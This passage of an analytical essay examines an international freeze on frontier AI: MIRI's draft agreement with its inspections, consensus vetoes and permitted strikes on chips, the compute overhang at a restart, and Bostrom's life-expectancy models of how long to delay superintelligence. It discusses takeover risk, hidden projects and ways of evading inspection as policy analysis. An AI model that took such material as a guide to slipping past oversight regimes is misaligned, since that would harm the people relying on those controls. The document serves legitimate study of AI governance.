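But the draft has a serious gap, because the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection of their own territory. They are the council's first two members, and the council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus. The other country might treat a veto as evidence of cheating, but it couldn't force an inspection. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to run their own intelligence efforts as well, which would make a veto less damaging.

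Military sites are an obvious place to hide a project. Scher and colleagues don't exempt them, but they would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. They want to protect whistleblowers partly because countries may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military bases. They also warn that unequal inspection rules could weaken the agreement if some countries found them unfair.

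*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that both leaders want people involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how that would work. An army could keep people involved in those decisions and still train a model that a freeze forbids.

### Who enforces the enforcers

The usual penalties for a violation would be sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips. The draft lets a member do this when it has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, and it presumes that any unauthorised work above the limits has that aim. A member could therefore legally attack a country over an unauthorised training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is smaller than the one behind DeepSeek's V3.

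Scher and colleagues state these powers openly because they think deterrence works better when everyone understands the consequences. An attacker would have to use proportionate force, publish its reasons, stop once the threat was gone, and claim no territory. The council would review the attack afterwards. But because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any finding against its own attack, a protection that smaller countries would not have.

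The same institutions could help governments control their own people, since they would track researchers and concentrate computing power in a few places. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a successful superintelligence project could leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and public reporting as safeguards, and note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research.

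That reply is convincing if superintelligence is near and the alternative is an uncontrolled race. It is less convincing if the alternative is a paced system that limits companies without authorising military strikes. A war over a suspected data centre could be a global catastrophe, so the hazard rate of a freeze should include the probability of such a war.

### The jump at the restart

An overhang builds up when companies can't train stronger models but chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better methods. The first training run after the freeze then uses all of these gains at once. Lifland and colleagues compare the unused computing power to "dry tinder" because it could set off a very fast intelligence explosion if an international agreement collapsed.

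The rates that make an old model cheaper to copy also determine the size of the jump when a freeze ends. Pilz and colleagues report that chips deliver 1.41 times as much computation per dollar each year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that methods improve threefold a year. If both rates hold, a training run with the same budget becomes (1.41 × 3)^t times as effective after t years.

| What keeps improving | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
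|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 4.2 times | 76 times | 1,350 times |
| Methods only | 3 times | 27 times | 243 times |
| Chips only | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |

Suppose training budgets normally double every year but stay flat during a freeze. Without the freeze, effective computation would grow about 8.5-fold a year, so a 76-fold jump after a three-year freeze would equal roughly two years of normal progress. The freeze would delay the frontier by only about one year in the end, and those two years of progress would arrive in a single training run.

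Such a jump could be more dangerous than the same progress spread over two years. In the earlier example, the step hazard is 0.04 × v^2 a year, where v is the number of capability levels climbed in a year. Climbing two levels in two years adds 0.08 to the cumulative hazard. Climbing them in three months (v = 8) adds 0.64, so the chance of catastrophe is 47% instead of 8%. Safety research during the freeze would have to cut the hazard by a factor of eight to offset the faster climb. These numbers are invented, and the risk may not keep rising so steeply with speed, but the example shows how a badly managed restart could cancel the safety gained from the freeze.

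The most direct way to reduce the overhang is to limit chips and research as well as training. MIRI's agreement includes a research ban that covers chip design, and it would let the council cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth. If the bans worked perfectly, little would accumulate except spare chips. But most of the overhang would remain if people kept improving methods in secret, because methods account for a much larger share of it than chips do.

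A country could still use existing chips to try to build superintelligence quickly, before other countries can intervene. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could force a cheating country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they decided against this because people would lose the use of existing models. Two countries could instead install switches that let either one permanently disable the other's chips. Lifland and colleagues mention a related idea, "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to keep stored computing power from outlasting an agreement.

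Governments could also lift a freeze in stages. If they raised the limit on effective computation threefold every six months, companies would need about two years to use up a 76-fold overhang, and researchers could test each generation before the next one began. This works only if governments choose to end the freeze, because if it collapses when one country withdraws, nobody is left to enforce the stages.

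Another reply is that a freeze would discourage investment. Companies buy many of their chips to train better models, and a long ban would remove that reason to buy them. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually last only a few years, so after five years much of the original stock would need replacing. Fewer buyers would also mean less money for chip research. But the effect could be weak, because people would still need chips to run existing models, and companies that expected the freeze to end early might stockpile them. An uncertain end date would therefore discourage investment more than a fixed one.

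### A freeze that never ends

Some people fear that a temporary freeze would become permanent. This has happened with other agreements, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and was extended indefinitely by its members in 1995. Most people would count that as a success, but further research doesn't make nuclear weapons safe, whereas the case for an AI freeze usually depends on the hope that further research will make AI safe.

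MIRI's agreement would be hard to end. The council would need consensus to relax it, so the United States or China could keep the world frozen by refusing. One of them might refuse because it still feared AI, or because it expected to fall behind when development resumed. One possible condition for lifting the freeze is a settled consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence. Sceptics could withhold that consensus forever, since nobody can test a method on superintelligence without building it.

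Leaving the agreement would also be hard. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure could restart the AI race. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

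Permanent agreements do end, though. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned most intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. An AI freeze would face stronger pressure, because a country that secretly resumed development could gain an enormous advantage. A freeze therefore seems more likely to collapse than to become permanent, at least while both countries believe that AI will decide which of them is stronger. It could also fail by binding honest countries indefinitely while a secret project continued elsewhere.

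An expiry date would make a freeze less likely to become permanent. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can tighten the computing limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The whole freeze could likewise lapse unless a vote renewed it every two or three years. But each vote would give companies and governments a date to prepare for, and one veto could end the freeze before the safety work was finished. A renewal rule would be safer if a failed vote led to a slowly rising limit instead of removing all limits at once.

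## The benefits a freeze would forgo

Even if everyone complied with a freeze, some people would die of diseases that stronger AI might have helped to cure. The size of that loss depends on how much of AI's benefit requires stronger models. Hospitals and laboratories are still learning to use the models they have, and a freeze wouldn't stop them.

### What existing models can still deliver

The best recent evidence from science is a survey of 637 American and British researchers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines it with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

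Those hours haven't brought a matching rise in tested results. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users.

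Checking is much easier in some fields than in others. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and try it in a living system to find out whether it works. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

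Existing models already produce more ideas than laboratories can test. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés described an unpublished problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind. Within two days it produced five explanations of how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the first on the list was the hypothesis his team had spent most of a decade working out. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) describes laboratory experiments that supported Co-Scientist's suggestions for treating liver scarring and a form of leukaemia with existing drugs. Both companies are promoting their own product, and drugs that work in a dish may still fail in patients. But doctors could run trials of them during a freeze.

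Scientists may also be leaving some of the models' abilities unused. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the sessions mostly involved data analysis and writing, and seldom involved generating ideas or collecting data, the tasks that scientists rated most important. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar pattern among 1,819 ChatGPT users, for whom reading and writing made up over half of scientific messages on average. Scientists can gain a lot without a new model if they avoid using AI for tasks such as generating ideas out of habit, but they need a better model if they avoid it because it does those tasks badly.

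### What would have to wait

The Anthropic study also modelled how far AI could raise scientific output. In statistics and computer science, output would roughly double with current abilities and rise 15- or 16-fold if AI automated every step that isn't physical. The researchers present these as scenarios, not forecasts. Some of that automation could come from better software around existing models, but a freeze would probably delay much of the further increase.

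Laboratory work limits the gains from AI in biology and chemistry, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes. If half of a project's time goes on experiments, automating everything else can at most double its speed. But a stronger model could also choose better experiments. With the same staff and equipment, a laboratory that now tests 20 ideas to find one that works would make four times as many discoveries if it had to test only five.

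A one-year freeze would therefore probably set medical progress back by less than a year, since laboratories have plenty of untested ideas to work through. A five-year freeze would set it back further, because laboratories would spend longer testing ideas that are weaker than those a better AI model could have given them. These losses differ in kind from the lost services in Gan's model, which measures how much computing customers receive, not what they would have done with it.

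### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom makes the strongest claim about what people could lose through delay. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that superintelligence goes well and produces medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people of that age die each year. If that rate stayed constant, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

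If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises average remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A gain of only 20 years gives

(1 − x) × 60 > 40,

and the break-even risk falls to 33%. In general, a gain of g years justifies a risk of up to g/(40 + g) on this measure. A single extra year would justify about 2.4%, which is a more relevant figure for the next model on a company's schedule, since nobody expects that model to end ageing.

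Bostrom also considers the possibility that superintelligence would make lives better as well as longer. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, the break-even risk for the 20-year gain would rise from 33% to 67%. Caring less about the distant future lowers the break-even risk. If each year of life counts 3% less for every year one has to wait for it, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.

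The break-even risk also differs between people. Someone with ten years left to live who stood to gain 20 more would break even at a 67% risk, while a child with 70 years left and the same gain would break even at 22%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

### How long people now alive should wait

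The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it is little help in judging a temporary freeze. Bostrom's timing model is more useful for that. It applies the earlier condition for taking a single dangerous step, but with each person's ordinary chance of dying as the background hazard. The table gives some of his results, assuming no discounting and a rise in life expectancy to 1,400 years.

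| Yearly fall in the risk of launching | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The recommended wait before launch is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting then achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. Discounting at 3% a year lengthens many of these waits. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, for example, discounting changes the recommendation from launching now to waiting 29 years.

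But Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people die during a short wait. It gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths annually. The real figure he cites, 170,000 deaths a day, comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next five. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years.

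The assumed death rate greatly affects the case for a freeze. Suppose a five-year freeze delayed superintelligence by five years, and launching now carried a 20% risk. At Bostrom's death rate, safety research would have to cut the risk below 10% for the freeze to lengthen lives on average. At the real rate, cutting it to about 17% would be enough. About 310 million people would still die during those five years, before superintelligence arrived.

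### Dangers during the wait

The death rate might also change as AI nears AGI, and Bostrom thinks a sharp change is more likely to be a rise than a fall. Systems just short of AGI could help more people make biological weapons, control swarms of armed drones, disrupt politics or provoke a major war, while new medicines would still have to go through trials. He concludes that such dangers make waiting more harmful and favour a short pause.

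In one of his scenarios, a finished system has a 20% risk and safety research is fast at first. Doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months, but in his model that means some 200 million extra deaths a year. GovAI estimated 12,000 extra deaths a year from lone attackers with AI-assisted biology, so misuse of that kind would have to become more than 10,000 times deadlier to have that effect. A world war might kill enough people, but the misuse that people can already attempt with today's models would hardly change the timing.

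Falling death rates would have the opposite effect. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Existing AI could help develop such medicine sooner, in which case people now alive would lose much less from a freeze than his main figures imply.

### What the life-expectancy argument leaves out

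The most obvious omission is future generations, whose loss through extinction was central to Bostrom's earlier work. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for them. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and these people would still expect to live about 1,000 years. So even with the inflated death rate, a small concern for future generations lengthens the wait considerably.

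Bostrom replied to such critics that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live centuries from now. But most voters would still care if humanity went extinct, even if everyone now alive got to finish a pleasant life first.

Häggström anticipates this defence in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls Bostrom's stated limits a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one that counts future people. He also objects that the models measure well-being and ignore most of what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

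Bostrom's main models also assume the medical gain. He told one critic that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. Doubt about the cure lowers the break-even risk less than one might expect. If a safe superintelligence had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise left people with 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. Even a 1% chance would give a break-even risk of 25%. The simple model values the thousandth year of life as much as the coming year, so a tiny chance of an enormous lifespan outweighs almost everything else. Bostrom's later versions give less value to very distant years, and their results favor more caution.

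Another commenter pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model doesn't show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", only that average life expectancy would rise. He added that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to advance. Both replies are fair, but they also mean that his break-even figures are not enough to justify a policy.

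Häggström's last complaint is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he wouldn't require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In reply to a similar objection, he said that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that someone can still set out the risks to inform that choice. But one patient's surgery doesn't endanger anyone else. A freeze also imposes a choice, since people with fatal illnesses haven't agreed to wait, and they could easily lose a worldwide vote. Most of them could at least take part in that vote, whereas a company that launched superintelligence on its own would decide for everybody.

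### More money or more life

Economists reach a more cautious answer when they consider wealth instead of lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones studied how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and society should tolerate much more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

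A simplified example shows why. Let a year of life at today's income be worth 6, and let c be future income as a multiple of today's. If extra income loses its value slowly, a year is worth 6 + ln(c). If it loses its value quickly, a year is worth 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however rich people become. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting for each gain if only people now alive count.

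| Gain if all goes well | Income loses value slowly | Income loses value quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the income | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times the income | 43% | 14% |
| 10 times the income and twice the remaining life | 64% | 57% |

Someone who already lives comfortably would gain little from a hundredfold increase in income but could enjoy every extra year of life. The case for accepting a high risk of extinction from stronger models therefore depends mainly on whether they would help people live much longer. If they would make people richer without extending their lives much, the benefits lost to a freeze would justify far less risk.

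*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for humanity would often choose never to build AI that can do all economically valuable work if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. This result reverses only if the value of extra consumption can grow without limit. The paper considers only AI takeover, so counting misuse would make the planner more cautious.

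### Benefits without superintelligence

A freeze would forgo much less if specialised AI could provide most of AI's benefits. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system that lacks at least one of these can remain what he calls Tool AI, which people can control and which he thinks could transform medicine and science. He would cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and would have humanity build stronger, more independent systems only by deliberate choice, once it knew how to do so safely.

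The survey evidence partly supports him. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants, and that general language models help with analysis, programming and writing, while specialised ones predict things such as the shape of a protein. A freeze on general models would leave both kinds in use and could, like MIRI's proposal, allow the specialised ones to improve.

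Aguirre's claim is weaker where progress depends on combining many kinds of work. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. An AI scientist that chose its own experiments, ran them with robots and learned from the failures might clear the backlog much faster than a collection of tools. Such a system would also need much of the autonomy and generality that Aguirre wants to keep apart.
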